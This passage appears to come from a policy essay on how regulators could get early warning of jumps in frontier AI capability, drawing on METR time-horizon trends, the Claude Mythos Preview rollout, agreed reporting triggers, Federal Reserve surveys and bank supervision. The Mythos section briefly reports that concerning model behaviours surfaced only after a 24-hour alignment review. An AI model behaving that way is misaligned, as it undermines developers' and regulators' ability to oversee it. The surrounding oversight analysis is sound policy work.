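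Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores on two public benchmarks, RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering. They concede that the tests are hard to run reliably and that the best models may be close to the maximum score. They also suggest asking how internal models differ from public ones, which doesn't depend on any particular benchmark. This question works best with a specific skill and comparison, such as how many of the same 50 hacking tasks each model completes. They would also ask whether the internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, which gives outsiders some indication of its likely safety training.

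### How the company uses its models

Some indicators need no test, such as the share of a company's internal computing that goes to running its internal models. Charnock and colleagues would average this share over the month before the report. A sharp rise suggests that staff have found a model worth using heavily, but it could also mean that a new data centre has opened, so the figure is more useful as a reason to ask questions than as a warning. Firms have reason to keep the figure private, because a rival that saw the shift might speed up its own research. A regulator could accept an index set at 100 in the first month, which shows the trend without revealing the number of chips.

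Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want an independent auditor to verify how a company divides all its computing. In their example, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, while the rest is used for safeguards or sits idle. A company would find it harder to misrepresent an audited split than most of the answers on the list, but regulators would learn little from it about what any model can do.

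Charnock and colleagues would also ask how long AI agents work without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. If that proportion falls, the company is trusting its models with more or is in a hurry, and a regulator would want to know about either. Companies may hesitate to answer because high autonomy invites scrutiny.

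The last candidate is the speed-up of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used inside access to estimate it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the result as roughly a doubling in the rate of progress, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had separately reported that using Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Both figures can be right, since people who work four times faster still wait for chips and experiments, but a regulator has to specify which one it wants. The speed-up is useful for setting deadlines, because if progress doubles in speed, a report goes out of date in half the time. However, it changes too slowly, and estimates of it are too uncertain, to reveal a particular jump.

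The best combination for early warning seems to be a new model's test results for each dangerous skill, compared with those of the company's public models, and the date staff first use the new model. The regulator can use perplexity to estimate when to expect those results. The other measures can go in a routine report.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. This measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, horizons will grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months.

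Reports on a fixed schedule may often come too late for a regulator to prepare for a new model's release. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for 60 days before releasing it, close to the America First Policy Institute's estimate of two months, and the regulator needs six weeks (42 days) to prepare. A report then gives enough warning only if it arrives in the first 18 days of internal use. If reports come every 90 days, the chance of that is 18/90, or 20%.

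| Interval between reports | Growth in horizons between reports | Chance of a report before release | Chance of at least six weeks' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 100% | 60% |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 67% | 20% |
| 1 year | 10 times | 16% | 5% |
| 18 months | 32 times | 11% | 3% |

These figures assume that each report is up to date on the day it arrives. If a company takes 30 days to prepare a quarterly report, the chance of six weeks' warning drops to zero, because 30 days of preparation plus 42 days of response is more than the 60 days available.

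Quarterly reports, such as those California's SB 53 requires, can therefore show a trend but will usually come too late to warn regulators about a particular model. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Most of the early warning would come from the reports triggered by significant changes. A company that reported within three days of first using a model internally would give 57 days' warning in this example.

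### How far to trust the trend

The growth factors depend on the doubling time, which looks more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a 10% error makes little difference over a quarter, with growth of between 1.7 and 1.9 times. Over 18 months, growth could be anywhere from 23 to 47 times, even if the doubling time stays constant.

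Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A trend line that includes the earlier, easier stretch could overestimate future growth.

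The trend also covers a narrow range of work. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. Models lag on work that requires judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Benchmarks can also overstate how well models do everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees on its internal tasks and 41 times as long as those at Google. A regulator worried about biological weapons shouldn't use a doubling time measured on software tasks.

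Individual jumps are harder to identify than the trend. Early in 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The estimated growth of 2.4 times exceeds the 1.6 times that a 3.6-month doubling would predict, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second figure. Even if the first figure was exact, the growth could have been anything from 1.1 to 13 times. The tests had too few long tasks to distinguish a remarkable model from an ordinary one, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. Regulators need harder tests ready before the models that will require them arrive.

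### Claude Mythos Preview, from first use to CISA

Claude Mythos Preview is a real case to compare with this arithmetic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says staff first had an early version for internal use on 24 February 2026. A 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, came before wide internal use. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after the review, while the company was monitoring staff use. It is not public when training ended or when a checkpoint first showed unusual hacking skill.

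Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after that first internal use. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company gave a group of large technology and cybersecurity firms access under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences. By then the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

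Parts of the government knew earlier. *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), an online digest of intelligence news, says that the National Security Agency, several parts of the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) received briefings on the model's full capabilities before the announcement. The digest is weak evidence for which agencies were briefed, but an Anthropic co-founder confirmed on the record that the company had briefed the administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). The dates of the first briefings are not public, so the government's lead time could have been anywhere from a day to most of six weeks.

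Other officials learned later. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center issued its bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), on 28 April, three weeks after the announcement. It dates the preview's release to 14 April, a week later than Anthropic does. Anthropic briefed federal agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

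CISA, which helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure, waited longest for access to the full model. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that the agency had received access about a week earlier, after missing the initial rollout. That was about 64 days after the announcement and 106 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons roughly double in 106 days. CISA still had no clear guidance from the White House.

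If the digest is right, CISA heard about the model before the public did but could not try it for the next two months. A briefing is enough to start planning, but defenders need to run a model on their own systems to find out what it would break. A notification rule should therefore treat telling an agency about a model and giving it access as separate duties, each with a deadline.

### Triggers agreed in advance

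A trigger is an event that obliges a firm to notify the regulator, without anyone first deciding whether the news is important enough. Many current promises leave that decision to the firm. For instance, the version of Anthropic's safety policy released the day Mythos Preview entered internal use required the company's risk reports to cover an internal model when the company determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

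Charnock and colleagues' phrase "significant change" has the same weakness until somebody defines it. They point to a proposal by Delaney and colleagues to tie reports to the safety case, a developer's written argument that its use of a model is safe enough. The developer has to write a new report when a change invalidates the argument, with more detail for bigger increases in risk. This spares companies a full report when little has changed. But developers write their own safety cases and can word them loosely enough that most surprises won't invalidate them, so measurable triggers are a useful supplement.

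The set below is an example. The margins would have to differ by skill, and the regulator and developer would agree on them before training begins.

| Event | What the developer must do | What the regulator does first |
|---|---|---|
| The company approves a training run that it expects to beat its best model by a set margin | Send its forecast to the regulator within 14 days | Reserves testers and prepares harder tests |
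| A checkpoint beats the last model reported by a set margin in hacking, biology or AI research | Send the results and logs to the regulator and the government's testing body within 72 hours | Has testers rerun a sample within a week, then alerts the agency that protects the likely targets |
| Staff outside the testing team begin using a new model | Notify the regulator within 24 hours and give named agencies access within 14 days | Starts monthly reports and tests the model against important systems |
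| Human experts review less than half of the changes to the training pipeline | Notify the regulator within 7 days | Asks what replaced the review and shortens the reporting interval |
| None of these events happens for 90 days | Send a signed statement saying so | Compares the statement with the company's next release |

The signed statement deals with the problem of silence, because a regulator can punish a false statement. Triggers also need a testing timetable, or a company can avoid the second trigger by not testing for dangerous skills. Tests could take place each time the total computing used in the training run doubles, and again after reinforcement learning.

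The baseline also matters. If the margin is ten points above a firm's latest public model, a firm that improves by nine points at a time and releases each version will never have to notify anyone. Measuring from the last model the firm reported prevents this, because the second nine-point step brings the total to eighteen.

Low margins produce false alarms. Suppose five developers each test four skills every two weeks, and 5% of the tests wrongly show a jump. That makes 520 tests and 26 false alarms a year, and officials might soon stop taking them seriously. Requiring two tests in a row to show the jump cuts the number to about one a year, if their errors are independent, but delays the response to each real jump by another week or two. A regulator can avoid most of the harm from that delay by bringing in its own testers after the first result, and the agencies that would have to respond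 once the result is confirmed.

Charnock and colleagues warn that frequent triggers could lead companies to submit rushed or inaccurate reports. The first notice can therefore be very short, giving the model's name, the skill, the two scores and a person to call. A fuller account can follow a week later.

Under the third trigger, Anthropic would have notified the regulator by 25 February, 41 days before it announced Mythos Preview. If the agreement had also named CISA as an agency to receive access, CISA could have started running the model by 10 March, three months before it did.

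## Regular surveys of firms, as in the Federal Reserve's Beige Book

A trigger relies on the developer to notice and report an event, whereas in a contact survey officials regularly question many firms. Central banks have used such surveys for decades because official economic statistics arrive late. In the Federal Reserve's short video *The Beige Book* (2025), staff explain that talking to contacts lets them spot a trend before it appears in the data.

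### How the Fed gathers and writes the report

Eight times a year, each of the Fed's twelve regional banks writes a report on its own district, and one of them, in rotation, also writes a national summary. According to the Federal Reserve's *Beige Book* page, the information comes from the banks' own directors and from interviews and online questionnaires with businesses, community organisations, economists and others. The banks look for contacts who can give accurate information and who together cover a wide range of activity, rather than choosing them at random. This suits a survey meant to find out early what well-placed people have noticed, though it would be a flaw in an opinion poll.

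Staff ask mainly about what has changed in the past six to eight weeks. The Minneapolis Fed's *What Is the Beige Book?* (2025) describes one district's methods. The bank runs a general business survey every month and surveys particular industries, such as construction and tourism, a few times a year. It expected more than 5,000 responses in 2025. It also holds roundtables and one-to-one interviews, and buys private data on payrolls and card spending.

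Analysts then condense all this into a few pages, using a standard vocabulary. They describe activity as up, down or flat, and changes as slight, modest, moderate or strong. Fed policy forbids them to publish anything that might identify a source, so if three local manufacturers are cutting jobs, readers may learn only that factory employment fell modestly.

The Beige Book began as an internal document in 1970, when Arthur Burns, the Fed's new chairman, wanted written reports to replace the oral ones that the regional banks' presidents gave at meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates. The first edition, prepared for the meeting of 26 May 1970 according to Time, had a red cover, and for thirteen years only policymakers saw the Red Book. *The Federal Reserve's Beige Book* (Rolnick and Runkle, 1999) recounts how it became public. Walter Fauntroy, the District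 of Columbia's delegate to Congress, asked the Fed to publish its Green Book, which contains the Fed's own forecasts. The Fed refused and offered the Red Book instead, with a beige cover and without the names of businesses. It also released each edition two weeks before the committee met, so that nobody would think the report decided interest rates.

Rolnick and Runkle found no important difference in how well the national summary predicted economic growth before and after 1983, when publication began, although publication could have made contacts more guarded.

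### What the answers add to published data

To test the report, economists turn its words into numbers and compare them with GDP growth. For *How Well Does the Beige Book Reflect Economic Activity?* (1998), which became a journal article in 2002, Balke and Petersen read every edition from July 1983 to January 1997 in random order, with the year blanked out, so that knowing what happened next wouldn't influence them. Each of them scored every section from −2 to 2, and their scores had an average correlation of about 0.75. The average of the scores for individual industries explained about half of the variation in growth in the current quarter, and the scores for the national summary explained 38%. Both the industry and summary scores contained information that the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts, had missed.

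Rolnick and Runkle found the Beige Book less useful. Their colleagues scored 265 editions going back to 1970. The national summary explained about 30% of the variation in growth, while private forecasts explained about two-thirds, and adding the summary to those forecasts did not significantly improve them. The two studies covered different years, used different forecasts and compared their scores with different versions of the GDP figures, so it's hard to say why they disagree. One likely reason is that Rolnick and Runkle used only the national summary, which was the weakest of Balke and Petersen's measures.

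Later work supports reading the district-level detail. In *Regional Economic Sentiment*, Filippou, Garciga and colleagues (2024) used a language model to label each sentence in 468 editions as positive, neutral or negative. A report's score is the number of positive sentences minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total of both, so 30 positive and 10 negative sentences give 0.5. The district scores helped to identify and forecast recessions even when the researchers included the national score, which added nothing significant to the district scores.

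That test used the full history, while *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment* (2025) repeated it using only the data available at each date from 1985 onwards. A simple average of the twelve district scores did best, slightly better than weights fitted to past data. Given a random recession month and a random ordinary month, the model would assign the recession month the higher risk about 96% of the time.

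Simpler software does worse. Armesto, Hernández-Murillo and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring the Information Content of the Beige Book*, counted optimistic and pessimistic words in editions from 1970 to 2005 and could explain only 15 to 18% of the variation in growth. Their optimism score correlated at just 0.13 with Balke and Petersen's human scores, so the software probably missed much of what a reader would see. The Boston report explained 18% of the variation in local employment growth and the St. Louis report less than 2%, while the Atlanta report explained no significant share. In most districts the report fitted the regional bank's home city better than the district as a whole, perhaps because staff have their best sources nearby.

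The information goes stale quickly. Balke, Fulmer and Zhang (2017) found that a new edition contains information about current activity that other data don't, but loses most of this advantage within three weeks. Du, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Anecdotes Matter?*, found that the report improved estimates of growth in the current quarter, even alongside news coverage and professional forecasts, but added nothing significant to them for the next quarter. Recession forecasts show much the same pattern. When Burke and Nelson (2025), in *The Beige Book's Value for Forecasting Recessions*, added the report to financial indicators such as stock prices, their three-month forecasts improved and picked up the 1990 recession, which the indicators alone had missed. At twelve months the benefit was unclear, and the combined model was late to detect the Great Recession, which the financial indicators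 had predicted well in advance.

The Beige Book may be most useful when conditions change suddenly. Five of Balke and Petersen's six Beige Book measures beat the Blue Chip forecast between 1990 and mid-1993, a period that included a recession, and the Beige Book reflected the recession's start and end sooner. From mid-1993 to 1996, when there was no recession, the advantage disappeared. One recession is thin evidence, but it may be relevant to regulators because capability jumps are also sudden changes.

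Since 2021 the reports have been a poor guide to recessions. The real-time model raised false alarms in November 2022, in the autumn of 2023 and in April 2025. The last followed a large package of new tariffs, but the earlier two had no such obvious cause. Business contacts may have been honest about their gloom, but it no longer matched output, which kept growing. An AI regulator that asked people how impressed they were with the latest models would run the same risk, because excitement about AI also spreads from person to person.

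### Loan officers and the Bank of England's Agents

In a narrower survey, the Fed also asks banks whether they have made loans harder or easier to get. The *Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* covers up to 80 large domestic banks and 24 US branches and agencies of foreign banks, generally every quarter. Banks take part voluntarily. Staff at the regional Reserve Banks email the questions to a senior loan officer at each bank and phone if an answer is missing or unclear, according to the Fed's *Supporting Statement B for the Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey*.

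The main question for loan officers is whether their bank has changed its lending standards, so they can answer without forecasting anything. Lown and Morgan (2006), in *The Credit Cycle and the Business Cycle*, found that these changes explained far more of the variation in business lending and output than interest rates on loans did. An earlier paper by Lown, Morgan and Rohatgi found that after banks report tighter standards, commercial lending typically plummets and output falls. A regulator could likewise ask AI developers about decisions they have already made. When a model has reached the ceiling of the available tests, a new restriction on which staff may use it could be more informative than its scores.

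Decisions can have several causes, however. Banks may tighten their lending standards because the economy is already weakening, in which case the tightening didn't cause the weakness. Bassett, Chosak and colleagues (2013), in *Changes in Bank Lending Standards and the Macroeconomy*, adjusted for this using each bank's individual answers. An AI regulator should likewise keep the individual answers as well as the totals, or it won't be able to tell whether a firm's decision was caused by a better model or by, say, a new data centre.

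The Bank of England relies more on conversation. Its Agents, who work from regional offices around the United Kingdom, visit firms and talk with their managers in confidence. They report to the committee that sets interest rates, and the Bank publishes a summary without names. Agents can ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a questionnaire, and they get to know a firm well enough to notice when its manager sounds different from usual. They also score what they hear so the committee can compare periods. The Bank supervises banks and insurers, but other staff do that work, and the Bank doesn't regulate other firms that Agents visit, such as furniture makers.

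### Why contacts answer candidly

Contacts have little to gain by lying, because no single answer leads to action against the firm that gave it. A manufacturer that wants lower interest rates could exaggerate its troubles, but its answer is one of thousands and the committee has many other sources, so the lie would change almost nothing. A slight reluctance to mislead is then enough to keep the manufacturer honest. An AI developer's private statement about a new model is also cheap talk, but the stakes are much higher because officials may react to that one statement.

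Anonymity protects contacts from customers, suppliers, competitors and investors who might use their answers against them. A retailer can tell the Fed that its sales are falling without worrying that its suppliers will find out and demand payment in advance.

A regional Fed bank that keeps surveying the same firm every few months can also compare the firm's answers with what happened later, and stop relying on a contact who is often wrong. In return, contacts can read how other firms in their region are doing. The Minneapolis Fed presents its surveys as this kind of exchange.

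The forecasting studies suggest that most contacts are truthful, because the reports would hardly track growth if they weren't. But they are weak evidence of whether a firm would be candid when the truth could hurt it, since the Fed's questions about sales and hiring rarely put contacts in that position. The loan officer survey is a better test, because the Fed supervises many of the banks that answer. Even so, a bank that reports tighter standards is admitting to caution, which supervisors seldom punish.

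### Five firms are too few

A survey of frontier developers would have about five respondents, which is too few for either averaging or anonymity to work.

Suppose all five firms report their best internal model's score on a common set of hacking tests, and scores usually rise by 2 points between rounds. In one round, four firms report a rise of 2 points and the fifth reports a rise of 12. The average rise is 4 points, which would look like a good round for the whole industry and hide an emergency at one company. Economists want the average because a recession affects most firms at once, but the AI regulator needs to see the largest increase, since a single model is enough to do the damage.

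The regulator could publish the largest answer without naming the firm, but that would barely disguise who gave it. Each of the other four firms could rule itself out, leaving four candidates, and chip orders and staff gossip might narrow the list further. Publishing only the average would also reveal information, because each firm could remove its own answer and calculate its rivals' exact average. Statistical agencies commonly withhold a figure when fewer than three firms contribute to it or when one firm accounts for most of it. Under such rules, an agency might have to withhold the answer an AI regulator is looking for.

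The regulator could keep the survey answers unpublished. That would protect a developer from its rivals, but officials would still know who had said what. The Fed's interviewers also know who their contacts are, but this does no harm because contacts face no consequences for their answers. If a developer reports a jump in hacking ability, officials may soon ask it to delay a release, so it has a reason to understate the jump. The only one of the Beige Book's protections left to discourage this is the developer's long relationship with the regulator.

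The Beige Book's timetable is also too slow. In the earlier example of a model used internally for 60 days, an answer is useful only if it arrives in the first 18. With eight rounds a year, about 46 days apart, the chance of that is 39%. If staff spend two weeks compiling a report before anyone acts on it, the chance drops to 9%. Someone with authority to respond should therefore read the answers as they come in rather than wait for the written report.

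### Asking the people around the developers

An AI survey would work better if most of the respondents were outside the leading developers. Hundreds of people see some sign of a new model before its release, and most of them have less to lose by talking about it than the developers do. The questions below ask about changes since the last round, as the Fed does, and about things that have already happened, as the loan officer survey does.

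| Respondents | Sample question about the past six weeks | Innocent reason for a striking answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Have you changed which staff may use your best internal model, or what they may use it for? | A routine reorganisation |
| Suppliers of training tasks and expert-written data | In which skills have developers ordered much more material, or much harder material? | A developer is catching up with a rival |
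| Cloud providers | Has any AI developer moved a large share of its chips from training models to running them? | A popular new product |
| Customers with early access | Has a model completed any task at which every earlier model you tried had failed? | Better instructions or tools |
| Security researchers and maintainers of widely used software | How many serious flaws did outsiders report to you, and how many of the reports appeared to come from AI? | A new reward for finding flaws |

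Suppliers could give the earliest signal. Developers buy reinforcement learning problems from outside firms, so a supplier may know that a developer wants its model to get better at breaking into industrial control systems months before the model can do it. But an order shows only what the developer is trying to achieve. Customers with early access can report what the model does, but much closer to release. The companies in Project Glasswing, for example, were using Mythos Preview while the public could only read about it.

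Cloud providers can see how many chips a customer uses, and often roughly how it uses them, but not what its models can do. There are only a few large providers, so their answers are nearly as hard to keep anonymous as developers' answers. They also aren't neutral, since Google develops frontier models itself and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI, so the regulator should treat their answers as it would a developer's.

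Many of these contacts will have signed non-disclosure agreements. Some will still be able to answer questions that concern only their own work, such as how many flaws a maintainer had to fix. For the rest, the government could ask developers to add a contract clause that lets suppliers and customers speak to the regulator in confidence. A US agency also generally needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act before it asks ten or more people the same questions. Clearance can take months, so the agency should get a broad set of questions approved before it needs them.

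The regulator then has to decide how many groups must report a jump before it responds. Suppose that in any round, each of the four groups outside the developers has a 50% chance of noticing a real jump and a 10% chance of reporting one that hasn't happened. If the regulator responds whenever any group reports a jump, it will catch 94% of the real ones but face nearly three false alarms a year. Waiting for a second group to report one would lower the share caught to 69% and reduce false alarms to about one every two and a half years. A reasonable compromise is to phone the developer after one group reports a jump and to ask for test results after two.

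Those figures assume the groups make their mistakes independently. The Beige Book's false alarms since 2021 suggest they might not, because people who follow the same news can all be wrong at once. Questions about counts and specific events should reduce this problem, since excitement can't easily change how many reports of flaws a maintainer received. They won't remove it, because excitement also prompts more people to look for flaws.

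Regulators also need to question the right person at each firm. The Fed sends its lending questions to a senior loan officer, not to the bank's press office, and an AI regulator should similarly question the head of testing at a developer or the engineer who runs the model at a customer. The interviewers should stay in the job for years and have no part in writing rules or imposing fines. They also need contacts in more than one city, or their reports may cover their home town best, as the Beige Book tends to.

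Publishing a summary twice a year would give contacts a reason to keep taking part. It could cover trends many respondents had noticed, such as how quickly AI-written flaw reports were increasing, and leave out anything only one firm had revealed. For the general pace of progress, a simple average across the groups is probably good enough, as it was for the Fed's districts.

The regulator could start with a confidential survey, as the Fed did, and test whether the answers predict capability jumps. After outside researchers have tested a publicly released model, someone who hasn't seen their results could score the earlier survey answers, much as Balke and Petersen scored old editions without knowing the year. With only a few large jumps a year to check against, the regulator would need several years to learn which contacts were worth listening to.

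## Standing confidential supervision, as in banking

Bank examiners can demand to see a bank's accounts, and they often learn about its weaknesses long before the public does. An interviewer surveying business contacts has no such power, and the contacts can decline to answer.

### How examiners learn what isn't public

US law lets federal examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Banks tolerate this because they can't operate without a charter, and most also want deposit insurance and the right to borrow from the Fed.

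Every bank files a quarterly financial report, known as a call report. Examiners then visit to check the figures, read internal documents, review the loans and talk to managers. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) describes one full examination every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks.

Large banks get closer attention. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps resident examiners at the biggest ones. The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each large bank it supervises. Each team meets managers and reads internal risk reports weekly, monthly or quarterly, and changes its examination plans when it learns something new. The Fed also runs horizontal examinations, in which examiners ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers.

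Examiners sum up their findings in a CAMELS rating. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. Examiners score each from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) and give the bank an overall score, which isn't an average of the six. A bad rating can raise a bank's insurance premium or block a merger, so managers care about it even though their customers never see it.

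When supervisors find a specific fault, they demand in writing that the bank fix it. A "matter requiring attention" gives the bank time to do so, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" is more urgent. If the bank doesn't comply, supervisors can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, which is an informal agreement to fix the problems. Beyond that, they can issue a cease-and-desist order, remove managers or end the bank's deposit insurance.

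### Secrecy, privilege and the duty to be open

Ratings, findings and examiners' reports are all confidential supervisory information. Under the Fed's rules they belong to the Fed, even when the bank holds the documents. The bank may show them to its directors and staff and, on certain conditions, to outside lawyers and auditors. It can't tell investors its rating, even a good one. An examiner who reveals a borrower's name without permission can go to prison for up to a year. In lawsuits, supervisors can also claim the bank examination privilege, which lets them withhold examiners' opinions and recommendations unless a court finds good reason to override it. The privilege doesn't cover plain facts.

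In most US courts, a company that shows a privileged document, such as legal advice, to one government agency loses the right to withhold it from others, including people who are suing the company. Congress removed this risk for banks in 2006. A bank can now give its supervisor a lawyer's memo about a suspected violation and still refuse to give it to a plaintiff. The law covers only submissions to financial supervisors, so an AI developer that showed the Commerce Department's testing centre its lawyers' assessment of a dangerous model would not have this protection.

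Lying to a federal official, such as a bank examiner, carries up to five years in prison, as does obstructing a bank examination. Falsifying a bank's books to deceive examiners carries up to 30 years and a fine of $1 million.

These penalties do little about a bank that fails to mention something. British rules cover such omissions. Principle 11 of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a firm to be open and cooperative, and to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice", even if nobody has asked. In 2013, the FCA's predecessor fined the insurer Prudential £30 million for not telling it about a plan to buy a large Asian rival until the news had leaked to the press.

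A similar duty would suit frontier AI, because officials may not know enough about an unreleased model to ask the right question. However, the firm has to judge what its regulator would expect to hear, and the Prudential fine came three years after the event. An AI regulator could make that judgment easier by publishing examples of what to report, such as a model that solves hacking tasks no earlier model could.

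### How much examiners know, and for how long

Researchers have compared CAMELS ratings with bank failures to test whether examiners know more than outsiders. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, took 9,880 US banks at the end of 1987, of which 244 failed in the two years starting the next spring. (The rating had no S at the time.) They ranked the banks by examiners' ratings and separately by a statistical model using seven figures from the call reports, such as capital and overdue loans. They then counted how many failures came from the worst tenth of each list.

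| Banks included, by age of rating | Number of banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Latest two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Latest three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Latest four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All banks | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

Recent ratings predicted bank failures about as well as the model did, but older ratings did much worse. Among the 2,008 banks whose ratings were based on data from 1986 or earlier, the ratings identified 59% of failures, while the model identified 95%. The published version, *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), reports that the ratings' accuracy starts to decline in the second or third quarter after an examination.

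The model owed some of its success to examiners, who make banks admit to bad loans. Those losses then appear in the call reports that the model uses. The model also needed data on past failures, typically 50 to 100 of them. An AI regulator has far fewer capability jumps to study, so for now it can't replace inspection with a formula. Even the model's list was mostly false alarms, since only about 215 of the 988 banks on it failed.

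*Supervisory information and the frequency of bank examinations* estimates that what examiners learn remains useful for longer, six to twelve quarters. The two results are compatible because an old rating can still contain some information after public data have become a better guide. The study also found that the information goes out of date much faster at troubled banks, which supervisors worry about most.

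Markets may also provide warnings. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) found that supervisors and bond rating agencies each knew things that would have helped the other predict changes in a bank's condition. Supervisors were generally less accurate than stock and bond markets, but a recent inspection could remove the disadvantage. Markets may be less likely to outperform an AI regulator, because investors can't easily price the hacking skill of a model they haven't seen.

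Ratings also depend on the examiner. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so a federal team is no more likely to arrive when a bank is in trouble. In the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset this by upgrading more. The gap was widest for management, the score that leaves the most room for judgment. States with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures.

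State supervisors disputed some of the data. They also complained that two of the four authors worked for the Federal Reserve system, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* The rotation still makes the result hard to dismiss, because both groups applied the same rules to the same banks. Two AI examiners could likewise disagree about whether the same test logs show a jump, so the regulator should first have them score a few past models and compare their answers.

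Supervision has these faults, but banks seem to behave worse without it. In 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department resigned rather than move, which left two field agents to monitor almost 500 institutions. The Fed economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche later used the episode as a natural experiment and found that the institutions took more risks while they had so little supervision.

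*Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) finds that closures almost never surprise bank supervisors. This is partly because supervisors often choose the closing date themselves, and the finding doesn't show that they acted in time.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021 as the start-ups deposited the money they had raised. Most of the deposits exceeded the insurance limit, so customers had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

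The Fed, Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure on 28 April 2023, seven weeks after the bank closed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff who hadn't supervised SVB wrote the review quickly and with the benefit of hindsight. The Fed also released documents it would normally keep confidential, so the case gives an unusually clear view of what examiners knew.

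The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. The table shows what supervisors learned and how they responded.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 examinations | The bank was breaching its own limits on interest rate risk | Made informal comments but issued no formal finding |
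| 2 November 2021 | Its liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plans were poor | Issued six findings and put off a new rating |
| 31 May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three urgent findings |
| 17 August 2022 | The bank was failing its own liquidity stress tests | Downgraded it for the first time since at least 2017, but still rated liquidity satisfactory |
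| October 2022 | The bank had changed its stress-test assumptions, which made the shortfall look about $13 billion smaller | Planned to examine the changes in 2023 |
| 15 November 2022 | Its model predicted rising interest income while that income was falling | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |
| 1 December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |
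| 14 February 2023 | SVB was an example of a large bank with significant risks | Briefed the Fed's Board |

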